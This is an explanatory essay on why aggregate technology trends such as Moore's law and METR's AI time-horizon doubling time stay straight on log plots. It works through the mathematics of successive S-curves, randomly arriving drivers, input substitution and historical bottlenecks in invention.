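# Why aggregate technology trends stay straight: successive S-curves, input substitution and the case of AI doubling times

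## What is a straight trend line, and why is it a puzzle?

An aggregate trend is the path over time of a measure that depends on many technologies or inputs. The number of transistors on a leading computer chip, for example, depends on optics, chemistry, circuit design and the size of the chip, among other things. Some aggregate measures grow by nearly the same percentage every year for decades. Engineers and forecasters usually draw these trends on a log plot, a chart whose vertical axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. Steady percentage growth forms a straight line on this chart, which makes it easy to extend into the future. Chipmakers have planned factories around one such line, and forecasters now use another to estimate when AI systems will complete software tasks that take a person a month.

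The individual technologies behind these lines do not grow so steadily. Each tends to start slowly, improve fast and then level off.

### Doubling on a log plot

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years.

| Year | Value | Gain over the previous four years | Log₂ of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 12 | 64 | 48 | 6 |
| 16 | 256 | 192 | 8 |
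| 20 | 1,024 | 768 | 10 |

On an ordinary chart, growth in the last four years takes up three-quarters of the height, and the values for the first eight years are hard to tell from zero. A log plot instead shows the number of doublings, given in the right-hand column. This number rises by 2 in every row, and the rows are equally spaced in time, so the line is straight.

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. If it has a constant value $T$, and the quantity starts at $N_0$, then

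$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}, \qquad \log_2 N(t) = \log_2 N_0 + \frac{t}{T}.$$

The slope of the line is $1/T$ doublings per year, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. On a chart, $T$ is the number of years between any two points on the line divided by the number of doublings between them. Growth of 100% a year gives a doubling time of one year, and growth of about 41% a year gives two years. Over ten years, the faster rate multiplies a quantity by 1,024 and the slower one by 32.

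Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. If a total is the product of two factors, its height on a log plot is the sum of their heights, and its slope is the sum of their slopes. Most of the puzzle is why the factors' slopes add up to a constant, as they must when the total's trend line is straight.

### The S-curve

An S-curve is a path of slow start, fast rise and levelling off. Its usual mathematical model is the logistic function:

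$$L(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $K$ is the ceiling where the curve flattens, $t_0$ is the date at which it reaches half the ceiling, and $r$ sets how fast it climbs. People often measure the speed of an S-curve by the time it takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The curve is at 10% when the exponential term equals 9, and at 90% when that term equals 1/9. These dates lie $\ln 9/r$ before and after $t_0$, so the rise time is $2\ln 9/r$, or about $4.39/r$. Long before $t_0$, the curve is almost a pure exponential with a doubling time of $\ln 2/r$, so the rise from 10% to 90% takes a little over six of those early doubling times.

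On a log plot, an S-curve looks like a straight line that bends over and goes flat. Its slope (in natural logarithms) is $r(1 - L/K)$, the starting slope times the share of the ceiling still unused. The line has nine-tenths of its starting slope at 10% of the ceiling, half at the midpoint and a tenth at 90%. The next table gives an S-curve that also starts at 1, with the same early doubling time of two years but a ceiling of 100.

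| Year | Value | Multiple of the value four years before | Log₂ of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 13.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 39.3 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 72.1 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 91.2 | 1.3 | 6.5 |

For the first four years, nobody could tell this curve from steady doubling or guess its ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 increases the value in year 4 by about 3%, less than the error in most measurements of technology, but increases the value in year 20 from 91 to 506.

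### Moore's law

The best-known straight line in technology began with five data points. In 1965 Gordon Moore, director of research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote a ten-year forecast of the industry for the trade magazine *Electronics*. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) tracked the number of components (transistors, resistors and so on) per chip at which each component cost least to make. Adding components to a chip spreads its cost over more of them, but eventually defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that number had been doubling roughly every year.

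Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that his data points ran from a single transistor in 1959 to a chip of about sixty components that Fairchild had not yet put on sale. He extended the line through them for another decade to predict 65,000 components in 1975. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, Chris Mack, a specialist in chip lithography, notes that Intel was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 that year. The forecast was too high by a factor of two, which on a log plot is one doubling fewer than the ten he predicted.

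Moore, by then at Intel, used the anniversary to break the growth down by source. Yearly doubling since 1959 meant a 65,000-fold increase, or 16 doublings. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, about 32 to finer circuit lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", chiefly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. These contributions equal roughly 4.3, 5 and 6.6 doublings.

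The largest of them, cleverness, was nearly used up. The active parts in the newest memory chips were already about as close together as they could be, and Moore expected cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four. Chip area and line width seemed likely to keep improving for years. So Moore forecast that the line would bend, from a doubling every year to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. It bent sooner. The new memory chips turned out to lose data when stray radiation hit them, so Intel dropped them and "the slope changed right away", as Moore wrote in 2006.

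After the bend, the line was straight again. Mack, writing in 2015, found that microprocessors had grown at a rate of about one doubling every two years since the early 1970s, and memory chips somewhat faster. The engineer Carver Mead named the regularity "Moore's law", according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the forecast. People have since applied the name to almost anything in computing that looks straight on a log plot. The narrow meaning is the useful one here, that the number of components on a leading chip doubles at a steady interval. Moore put that interval at one year in 1965 and two years in 1975.

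### The AI time horizon

A much newer trend line tracks what AI systems can do. Benchmarks, the standard test sets of AI research, don't work well for tracking a long trend because new models soon score close to the maximum on each one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of advanced AI models, proposed a measure with no maximum, called the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

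To get it, they assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, and timed skilled people on nearly all of them. The shortest kind takes a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?). One of the longer ones, which takes about eight hours, is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing special code for graphics chips. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

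$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time people need for the task, $p$ is the model's chance of success, $\beta$ is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. This is the logistic function again, but here it relates a single model's chance of success to task length. It has no bearing on whether horizons follow an S-curve over the years.

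GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long, or nearly twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line on a log plot to the frontier models of those six years and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% made the horizons four to six times shorter but barely changed the doubling time, to 204 days, so the line moved down and kept almost the same slope. The o3 model lay above the long-run line, which Kwa and colleagues took as a hint that growth may have become faster in 2024 and early 2025.

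The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, not how long the AI works on it. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the AI is often several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The person in the comparison is new to the project, closer to a freelance contractor than to someone who knows the code. A single point on the chart can be very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, more than three and a half doublings wide. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of their line more than the height of any point on it, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's score together.

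METR fitted a straight line rather than a logistic curve, which would allow for a ceiling, because it had seen no sign of growth slowing down. Without such a slowdown in the data, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### The puzzle

A driver is a technology, method or input whose improvement raises the aggregate. Drivers run out, as Moore's cleverness did once chips had no idle space left to remove. Something similar has happened on a small scale in AI. In a sample of failed attempts reviewed by Kwa and colleagues, 12 of the 31 by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model. Once a model has almost stopped making a particular mistake, reducing it further helps little, so further progress has to come from somewhere else.

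When drivers multiply, their slopes on a log plot add. If one flattens, the line bends unless other drivers steepen by the same amount at about the same time. Moore's line bent in 1975 because nothing made up for the loss of cleverness as a driver. The puzzle is that over the next forty years the component count of microprocessors still doubled about every two years, even though chipmakers replaced most of the materials and much of the equipment they had started with. The same puzzle applies to the time horizon over a shorter span. By Cotra's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, it has grown more than ten thousandfold since GPT-2, and any bend in the line has been upwards.

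There are five candidate answers, and more than one may be true of the same line.

1. On the succession account, new drivers take over as old ones saturate, so that a series of S-curves adds up to something nearly straight; the futurist Ray Kurzweil told this story about five generations of computing machinery.
2. Companies may plan to the line, treating it as a target and spending whatever it takes to stay on it, and Moore wrote that chipmakers who had noticed the pattern "deliberately tried to continue it".
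3. It could be coincidence: unrelated gains and losses happened to cancel for a while, and nothing obliges them to go on doing so.
4. A selection effect is a false impression created because only some trends, measures or periods are looked at, and few people remember that Moore's 1975 remarks on the growth of silicon wafers implied a 57-inch wafer by the year 2000, when the industry of 2006 was using 12-inch ones.
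5. The straightness may come from the construction of the measure, since equal steps on its scale need not be equally hard: Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

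## When do S-curves add up to a straight line?

Whether a series of S-curves adds up to a straight line, as the succession account requires, depends on how the drivers combine and when they arrive. The same S-curves can produce a staircase, a line that bends from the beginning, or a line too straight to distinguish from steady doubling with most measurements.

### Drivers that multiply and arrive in turn

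Suppose a new driver arrives at regular intervals, and each one multiplies the aggregate by ten. Before it arrives, a driver multiplies the aggregate by 1, so it makes no difference. Then its factor climbs to ten and stays there, and the next driver multiplies the result. On a log plot this becomes a sum:

$$\log Y(t) = \sum_i g\, s\!\left(\frac{t - iD}{w}\right), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

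Here $Y$ is the aggregate, $g$ is the gain from each driver in natural logarithms (about 2.3 for a tenfold gain), $D$ is the spacing between successive drivers' midpoints, and $w$ is the width, which sets how gradually each driver rises. A driver takes about $4.39w$ to rise from 10% to 90% of its gain. The logistic function describes the logarithm of a driver's contribution, so each driver traces a complete S on the log plot.

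Now move forward by one spacing. Every driver has reached the stage its predecessor was at, and one more driver is complete, so

$$\log Y(t + D) = \log Y(t) + g.$$

Points one spacing apart therefore lie exactly on a straight line with slope $g/D$, whatever the shape of the S. For example, if a new tenfold driver arrives every 6.6 years, the average doubling time is two years. The remaining question is how far the curve strays from the line between those points.

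The slope of the curve is a sum of identical bumps, one for each driver. Any regularly repeating pattern is an average plus a set of waves, and the Poisson summation formula, a standard result in mathematics, gives the size of the waves from the shape of a single bump. For logistic drivers, counting time from the midpoint of one of them,

$$\text{slope} = \frac{g}{D}\left[1 + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{2kx}{\sinh kx}\,\cos\frac{2\pi k t}{D}\right], \qquad x = \frac{2\pi^2 w}{D}.$$

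The function $\sinh x$ grows almost exponentially, so the waves shrink very fast as the drivers get wider. Unless the drivers are narrow, only the first wave matters, and the slope swings around its mean by a fraction of about $2x/\sinh x$. The level strays from the line by about $g/2\pi$ times that fraction, in natural logarithms. For tenfold drivers the full formula gives these figures:

| Rise from 10% to 90%, as a share of the spacing | Slope, as a share of its mean | Furthest the level strays from the line |
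|---|---|---|
| 44% | 13% to 250% | 52% above, 34% below |
| 75% | 57% to 150% | 19% above, 16% below |
| 100% | 80% to 121% | 8% above, 7% below |
| 150% | 97% to 103% | about 1% |
| 200% | 99.5% to 100.5% | about 0.2% |

In the first row, the trend is a staircase, because growth nearly stops between drivers and then runs at two and a half times its average rate. When the rise lasts as long as the spacing between drivers, each driver reaches 90% of its gain just as the next reaches 10%. Even this modest overlap keeps the level within 8% of a straight line. If the average doubling time is two years, the doubling time at any moment varies between about 1.7 and 2.5 years.

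A ripple of 7% or 8%, spread over several years, would be hard to notice in real data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how the costs of 53 technologies fell over time. For transistors, the logarithm of the cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, and the yearly change had a standard deviation of 0.24, which is large enough to hide the ripple. A straight log plot is therefore poor evidence either for or against underlying S-curves, because perfectly steady growth would look the same.

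The size of each driver's gain also matters. If each driver brings a hundredfold gain and its rise still lasts as long as the spacing between drivers, the level deviates from the trend by up to 16%. If each driver only doubles the aggregate, the level deviates by about 2%. The slope varies by the same fraction in both cases.

This assumes that new drivers keep arriving. If they stop, a log plot shows little sign of the coming slowdown. Consider again the case where each driver's rise lasts as long as the spacing between drivers. When the last driver reaches its midpoint, the aggregate is still growing about 15% faster than its long-run average, only slightly slower than at earlier midpoints. One spacing later, growth has dropped to about 5% of the average.

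### Generations that replace each other

A new technology often replaces the old one instead of multiplying its effect. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, who fitted six waves of roughly tenfold each to the density of transistors on chips, modelled this as a sum of ordinary S-curves:

$$Y(t) = \sum_i \frac{K_i}{1 + e^{-r_i (t - \tau_i)}}$$

Each generation has its own ceiling $K_i$, growth rate $r_i$ and midpoint $\tau_i$. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) treats the history of AI similarly, with each generation starting after the last one hits a bottleneck.

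The formula adds levels, not logarithms, so regular arrivals are no longer enough to produce a straight line on a log plot. Suppose every generation has a ceiling of 10. As they fill up one after another, the total goes 10, 20, 30, 40. The second generation doubles the total, the third raises it by half and the fourth by a third, so the log plot flattens even though every generation arrives on time. For a straight line, the ceilings of evenly spaced generations must rise by a constant ratio. With ceilings of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the total goes 10, 110, 1,110, 11,110, and each step is close to tenfold.

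When each generation's ceiling is ten times the last, and each generation takes as long to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling as the interval between generations, the total stays within 4.5% of a straight line. This is a closer fit than the multiplying drivers produce with the same timing. A new generation overtakes the old one at about a tenth of its own ceiling, while it is still growing at nearly its fastest percentage rate, which smooths the transition.

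A constant ratio is a demanding condition, because each generation has to add ten times as much in absolute terms as the one before. Drawings of stacked S-curves usually have a logarithmic axis, which makes these steps look equal.

The steps need not be equal for the line to stay straight, as long as their timing compensates. A generation that raises the ceiling a hundredfold must last twice as long as one that raises it tenfold to keep the same average slope, and one that raises it only threefold must last about half as long as the tenfold one. The log gain divided by the time it takes has to stay constant, and the same goes for drivers that multiply. However, the formulas give no reason to expect a generation with a smaller gain to end sooner.

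### Drivers that are all present from the start

It is tempting to think that any collection of multiplying S-curves will do, provided they level off at different dates. It won't. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proved a theorem about a product of $k$ logistic functions with evenly spaced midpoints:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

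Here $x$ is time, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ is the spacing. Before the first midpoint, $f$ grows like $e^{kx}$, which is a straight line on a log plot. After the last midpoint it is flat. In between, it is roughly

$$f(x) \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right),$$

which on a log plot is a parabola whose slope falls steadily from $k$ to zero. Ge and colleagues describe this middle stretch as exponential growth whose base decays. For anyone extrapolating a doubling time, the decay is the important part.

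The slope of an S-curve on a log plot only falls, so even the driver that reaches its ceiling last contributes its full percentage growth from the start. When the first driver saturates, the others don't speed up to replace its growth, because they are already growing as fast as they ever will.

If five such drivers would each double the aggregate every ten years on their own, together they double it every two years. As they saturate one by one, the doubling time rises to 2.5 years, then 3.3, 5 and 10, and growth stops when the last one saturates.

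Moore's breakdown of progress up to 1975 fits this pattern fairly well, since all three of his sources of progress (chip size, line width and cleverness) had been improving throughout. If cleverness had stopped improving while the other two continued at their old pace, the doubling time would have risen from one year to about 1.7 years, close to the two years Moore forecast.

To keep the slope constant, a new driver has to start growing whenever an old one saturates. Ge and colleagues apply a two-factor version of this model to AI and conclude that exponential progress ends if breakthroughs stop. This follows from the mathematics whether or not their account of AI is right. A driver can make up for the loss of an earlier one if it stays at a factor of 1 until a breakthrough starts its growth, but not if it has been improving all along, because that growth is already part of the slope.

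The bend can be very gradual when there are many drivers. In *Why is Moore's Law Exponential?*, a draft from 2003, Linas Vepstas argued that the line comes from a large number of small improvements. The purity of the silicon, the depth of etching, the motors in the factory equipment and even the threads on its screws all get a little better each year, and the gains multiply. Vepstas supported this with a familiar limit:

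$$e^x = \lim_{n \to \infty}\left(1 + \frac{x}{n}\right)^n$$

The limit shows that many small gains multiply to a large one, but we still need to explain why the gain would be equally large the next year. Vepstas treats the individual improvements as roughly linear, and a linear improvement shrinks in percentage terms. Suppose 35 features of a chip each improve every year by 1% of their starting level, and performance is the product of all 35. At first, performance doubles about every two years. After 20 years, each feature is 20% better than at the start, so the same yearly step is a smaller share of it, and the doubling time has grown to 2.4 years. Most people would probably still call that a straight line. After a century, the doubling time would be four years.

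So many small drivers can keep a line nearly straight for decades without new ones, provided each still has room to improve. Vepstas added a second condition, that the gains must all go into the same measure. In chips they went into speed, while similar progress in cars was spread across quieter engines, better fuel economy, safety, comfort and the radio, so no single number rose very fast.

### Drivers that arrive at random

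Nobody schedules most discoveries. Suppose drivers are all the same size but arrive at random, independently of one another, at some average rate. If the expected number of drivers in a period is $n$, the actual number has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$ (this is the Poisson distribution). The total log gain is $g$ times the number of drivers, so its standard deviation, as a share of its mean, is

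$$\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{gn} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The total log gain typically varies by 50% with 4 expected drivers and by 10% with 100. If the aggregate is expected to rise 10,000-fold over a period through 4 tenfold drivers, the range within one standard deviation is 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold. If the same expected rise comes from 100 drivers worth about 10% each, the range is roughly 4,000-fold to 25,000-fold.

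Drivers of unequal size make the spread wider. If the standard deviation of their log gains equals the mean, the 50% becomes 71% and the 10% becomes 14%. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen expected innovations of different sizes and speeds to produce this sort of irregularity around a rising trend, and warned that the ups and downs can be mistaken for regular cycles.

A more serious problem is that drivers may not be independent. A recession or a cut in research budgets can delay many of them at once. Suppose progress comes from 100 lines of work, each expected to produce one driver in the period, with a standard deviation of one. If the lines are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 10% of its expected value. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, it is 33%, and adding more lines barely reduces it.

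The cost data roughly show how lumpy progress is. If a cost fell only through sudden, random steps of equal size, the size of one step would equal the variance of the yearly change divided by the average yearly change, with all of these measured in logarithms. The last two columns below come from applying this formula to the averages and noise that Farmer and Lafond estimated.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in log cost | Standard deviation of the yearly change | Implied cost cut per step | Implied steps per year |
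|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 11% | 4.3 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 27% | 1.4 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 16% | 3.3 |

These numbers are crude. Shortages, gluts and measurement errors also add noise, so the real steps could be smaller. They could also be larger, because companies phase in a new technology over several years, which hides part of a large step. But tenfold drivers that arrived at random would be hard to hide. If they cut transistor costs suddenly, the yearly standard deviation would be about 1.1, more than four times the figure in the table. Even if each driver took 4.6 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its gain, the standard deviation would be about 0.4. The data are compatible with tenfold drivers arriving on a regular schedule, which cause little ripple, and with several small random steps a year. Costs and component counts are different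 measures, but for transistors they are closely related.

Averaging over longer periods also makes any slope look steadier. The blogger orthonormal (2011), in *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential?*, was struck by a log plot of the inflation-adjusted output of the United States since the Civil War, which follows a line of about 3.5% growth a year through 134 years of changing technology and politics. One commenter replied that yearly growth varies a lot and the line only looks good from a distance. Orthonormal answered that growth over ten-year periods was nearly constant outside the 1930s and 1940s. Averaging explains some of that steadiness, because if good and bad years are independent, ten-year averages vary only about a third as much as single years. It does not explain why the average itself shows no lasting change.

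### One late driver

In the earlier example, tenfold drivers arrive every 6.6 years and each one's rise lasts 6.6 years. If one arrives 3.3 years late, and each driver builds on the previous one, all the later drivers also slip by 3.3 years. Around the middle of the gap, growth drops to about 31% of its average, and the doubling time goes from two years to six and a half. The trend returns to its old slope once the late driver gets going.

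After the delay, the aggregate follows a line parallel to the old one but 3.3 years to the right, so at any given date it is lower than the old line by a factor of about 3.2. A delay of $\delta$ years permanently lowers the log plot by $g\delta/D$. Wider drivers make the flat stretch less flat, because the drivers on either side fill part of the gap, but they do not reduce the final shift. The doubling time is two years both well before and well after the delay, but a forecast made before the delay will be 3.3 years too early.

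If only one driver is late and its successors arrive on their original dates, the aggregate dips below the line and then climbs back to it when the missing gain arrives.

Farmer and Lafond compared two models that correspond to these outcomes. In one, the log cost is a fixed line plus noise, and a bad year has no effect on later years:

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

In the other, called a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so every shock stays in the level:

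$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the log cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change, and $e_t$ and $n_t$ are noise. Most of the cost records were too short for a formal test to tell the models apart. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods, which suggests that delays usually persist. Such a trend can keep a constant average slope and still wander far from any line fitted to its early years.

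US output seems to have behaved differently. It fell far below its trend line in the Great Depression and was back on it after the Second World War. A commenter on orthonormal's post pointed out that this is odd if growth depends only on the current size of the economy, because the loss should then have been permanent. Another commenter suggested that output was pulled back to the line by population, which had kept growing in the meantime. If a technology returned to its old line after a delay, that would likewise suggest that something other than the last driver determines when the next one arrives.

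S-curves can therefore add up to a straight line, but this takes either many small drivers or large ones that arrive at regular intervals. Doubling every two years for forty years is a millionfold increase, or about six drivers that each bring a tenfold gain. If six were the expected number and they arrived at random, the increase could easily have been anywhere from a few thousandfold to a few hundred millionfold. The arithmetic doesn't explain why drivers of that size would arrive every six or seven years with about the same gain each time, so the explanation has to come from whatever brings in the next driver when the last one runs out.

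## How can one input take over when another runs out?

When a driver slows down, it frees money and people for other work and changes the return on that work. This may be why the next driver arrives on time. Whether the trend line also stays straight depends largely on how well one input can replace another. An input is anything that goes into the aggregate, such as researchers, machines or chip area.

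### Growth accounting

Growth accounting splits the growth of an aggregate into contributions from its inputs. Each input contributes its own growth rate times its share:

$$g_Y = \sum_i s_i\, g_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\partial \ln Y}{\partial \ln x_i}$$

Here $g_Y$ is the growth rate of the aggregate $Y$, and $g_i$ is the growth rate of input $x_i$. The share $s_i$ is the percentage by which the aggregate rises when only $x_i$ rises by 1%. Economists usually assume that the shares add up to one, so that doubling every input doubles output, and they estimate each share from what firms spend on the input. If labour takes 60% of spending and machines take 40%, then 2% more labour and 5% more machines give 3.2% more output. The multiplying drivers in the previous section are a special case in which every share is one. For example, 1% more chip area adds 1% to the component count regardless of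 how fine the circuit lines are.

A log plot stays straight only if this weighted sum stays constant. When one input stops growing, the others must grow faster or the shares must shift towards the inputs still growing. The shares can also shift towards the one that has stopped.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes, for the same output, when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. If buyers switch completely to whichever input is slightly cheaper, the elasticity is infinite and the inputs are perfect substitutes. If they keep the same mix at any price, it is zero. The elasticity between a stereo's amplifier and its loudspeaker is close to zero because, as the economic historian Rosenberg (1969) pointed out in *The Direction of Technological Change*,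 a good amplifier is wasted on a poor loudspeaker.

For two equally weighted inputs $x$ and $y$ with a constant elasticity $\sigma$, the standard formula is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}y^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

With perfect substitutes, $\rho$ is 1 and $Y$ is the ordinary average of $x$ and $y$. As the elasticity approaches 1, $Y$ approaches $\sqrt{xy}$. At an elasticity of 0.5, $Y$ is $2/(1/x + 1/y)$, which depends mostly on the smaller input.

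Suppose both inputs start at 1. One doubles every year and the other never changes.

| Elasticity | Aggregate after 5 years | Aggregate after 10 years | Share of the growing input after 5 years | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 16.5 | 512.5 | 97% | 1.03 years |
| 1 | 5.7 | 32 | 50% | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.998 | 3% | 33 years |

At the start, each input has a share of one half, so the aggregate has a doubling time of two years in every row. With perfect substitutes, the growing input makes up an increasing share of the total, and the doubling time falls towards one year. With an elasticity of 1, the shares stay constant, so the line stays straight. With an elasticity of 0.5, the frozen input's share grows instead, and the aggregate can never pass 2, however large the other input becomes.

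If both inputs had been doubling every year before one of them froze, the aggregate would also have doubled every year. With any elasticity above 1, the aggregate eventually returns to that growth rate but stays permanently below its old trend line, by one doubling if the inputs are perfect substitutes and by two if the elasticity is 2. With an elasticity of 1, the aggregate follows a straight line again after the freeze, but at half the old slope.

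An elasticity slightly below 1 is hard to distinguish from 1 early on. After five years, the aggregate reaches 4.8 at an elasticity of 0.9 and 5.7 at an elasticity of 1, but only the first path has a ceiling, which is 512. Likewise, nobody can be sure from a few years of growth how well computing power replaces researchers in AI research.

### Moving effort to where it pays most

So far the growing input has kept the same pace. In practice, research managers can respond to a slowdown by moving people and money to something that is still improving. They gain from doing so until an extra dollar would bring the same return wherever they spend it.

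Take two drivers that multiply, and suppose each one's growth rate is proportional to the square root of the effort it receives, so that extra effort brings diminishing returns:

$$g = a_1\sqrt{e_1} + a_2\sqrt{e_2}, \qquad e_1 + e_2 = E$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the amounts of effort, $E$ is the total, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are how well each driver responds to effort. Growth is highest when effort is divided in the ratio $a_1^2 : a_2^2$. If the drivers respond equally well, each should get half. When the first responds only half as well as the second, it should get a fifth. Managers who allocate effort according to returns will therefore move most of it to the second driver well before the first runs out, which gives the second time to develop.

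Suppose two drivers together double the aggregate every two years, and then the first one saturates completely. If its researchers stay where they are, growth halves and the doubling time rises to four years. If they all move to the second driver, the doubling time rises to about 2.8 years. The move recovers only some of the lost growth because adding researchers to the second driver brings diminishing returns. Total effort would have to double to restore the old slope.

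With ten equal drivers, losing one matters much less. The doubling time rises to 2.2 years if nobody moves to the remaining drivers and to 2.1 if people do, and 11% more effort restores the old slope. When all the drivers are present from the start and nobody moves, the line bends because the surviving drivers never speed up. Reallocating effort speeds them up, but with diminishing returns it can't fully make up for the loss.

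People don't always move to a new technology so readily. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested two rival expectations on 25 technologies in six markets. Cautious investors and researchers might stay with the established technology, which would then improve in larger and more frequent steps than its successors. Or the new technology's appeal, and better information about its market, might draw resources away from the old one. Using a model in which performance stays flat between sudden jumps, they found that later entrants improved more often but in smaller steps, as the second account predicts. This evidence is indirect, because the pattern of improvement does not show where the money went.

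Individual technologies also improved irregularly. Sood and colleagues found that neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law, its counterpart for magnetic storage, held for every technology, even within a single market. Reallocation does not make each technology improve at a steady rate, whatever its effect on the aggregate.

### Bottlenecks and compulsive sequences

Moving effort away from a frozen input helps only if another input can replace it. Otherwise it is better to work on the frozen input itself. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, after five years a 1% improvement in the frozen input raises the aggregate by 0.97%, 32 times as much as the 0.03% from a 1% improvement in the growing input. With perfect substitutes the ratio is reversed, and there is little reason to work on the frozen input.

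Rosenberg used the term "compulsive sequences" for chains of inventions in which each improvement exposes the next problem. In the English cotton industry, Kay's flying shuttle made weaving faster, so spinners could not keep up. Better spinning machines then produced more yarn than the weavers could handle, and this eventually led to Cartwright's power loom.

In a later case from metalworking, Frederick Taylor and his associates showed cutting tools of a new high-speed steel at the Paris Exposition of 1900. The tools made heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of about 18 to 22. But existing machine tools could not run that fast or withstand the strain, so the new steel was of limited use until toolmakers redesigned the rest of the machine. Over the next decade they built heavier beds and stronger feeds, and replaced belt pulleys with gears that an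 operator could change by moving a lever.

Sometimes the solution already exists in another industry. Bicycle makers in the early 1890s learned to shape the outside of a wheel hub quickly with a forming tool, but drilling the inside still took much longer. They solved this with the oil-tube drill, which gunmakers already used to drill barrels. A channel of oil cooled the drill's cutting edge and cleared away chips. A new driver of progress can arrive soon after it is needed if engineers only have to adapt an existing tool.

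Rosenberg offered these cases as an answer to a problem in economics. John Hicks had argued in 1932 that when labour becomes expensive relative to machines, inventors will look for ways to save labour. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total costs and does not care which input it saves. Rosenberg concluded that because the incentive to cut costs is always present, it explains little about which invention comes next, or when. A visible bottleneck, by contrast, gives engineers a particular problem to solve. Growth accounting also provides a partial reply to Salter. If a 1% saving is equally difficult for every input, the firm gains most by saving the input with the largest share of its costs. With an elasticity below 1, an input's share rises when it becomes more expensive.

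When boilermakers went on strike at William Fairbairn's factory in Manchester, Fairbairn saw no chance of a quick settlement and developed a riveting machine to replace them, which he patented in 1837. By his account, two men and a boy with the machine could fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy could by hand in a twelve-hour day, a sixteenfold saving in working hours. The invention also changed the elasticity of substitution, since machines could now do work that had required skilled riveters. A later invention may let one input replace another that it can't replace today, and then a ceiling calculated from today's elasticity would be too low.

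These examples all ended in success, but Rosenberg wrote that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and some others in the same essay are less encouraging. James Watt's steam engine needed a more accurate cylinder than anyone could make, and the first one was hammered tin, with felt, paper and oiled rags filling the gaps. The engine became commercially practical only after a long search, when John Wilkinson's boring mill solved the problem. Armourers never found an adequate defence against firearms. A suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without the leg pieces, and by the mid-1600s most infantry wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin.

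A large reward can attract effort without producing a solution. Rosenberg noted in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that innovating firms have historically had high failure rates. Rosenberg also suggested that compulsive sequences were rarer in farming because farmers, unlike factory engineers, usually lacked the training to solve the problems they saw.

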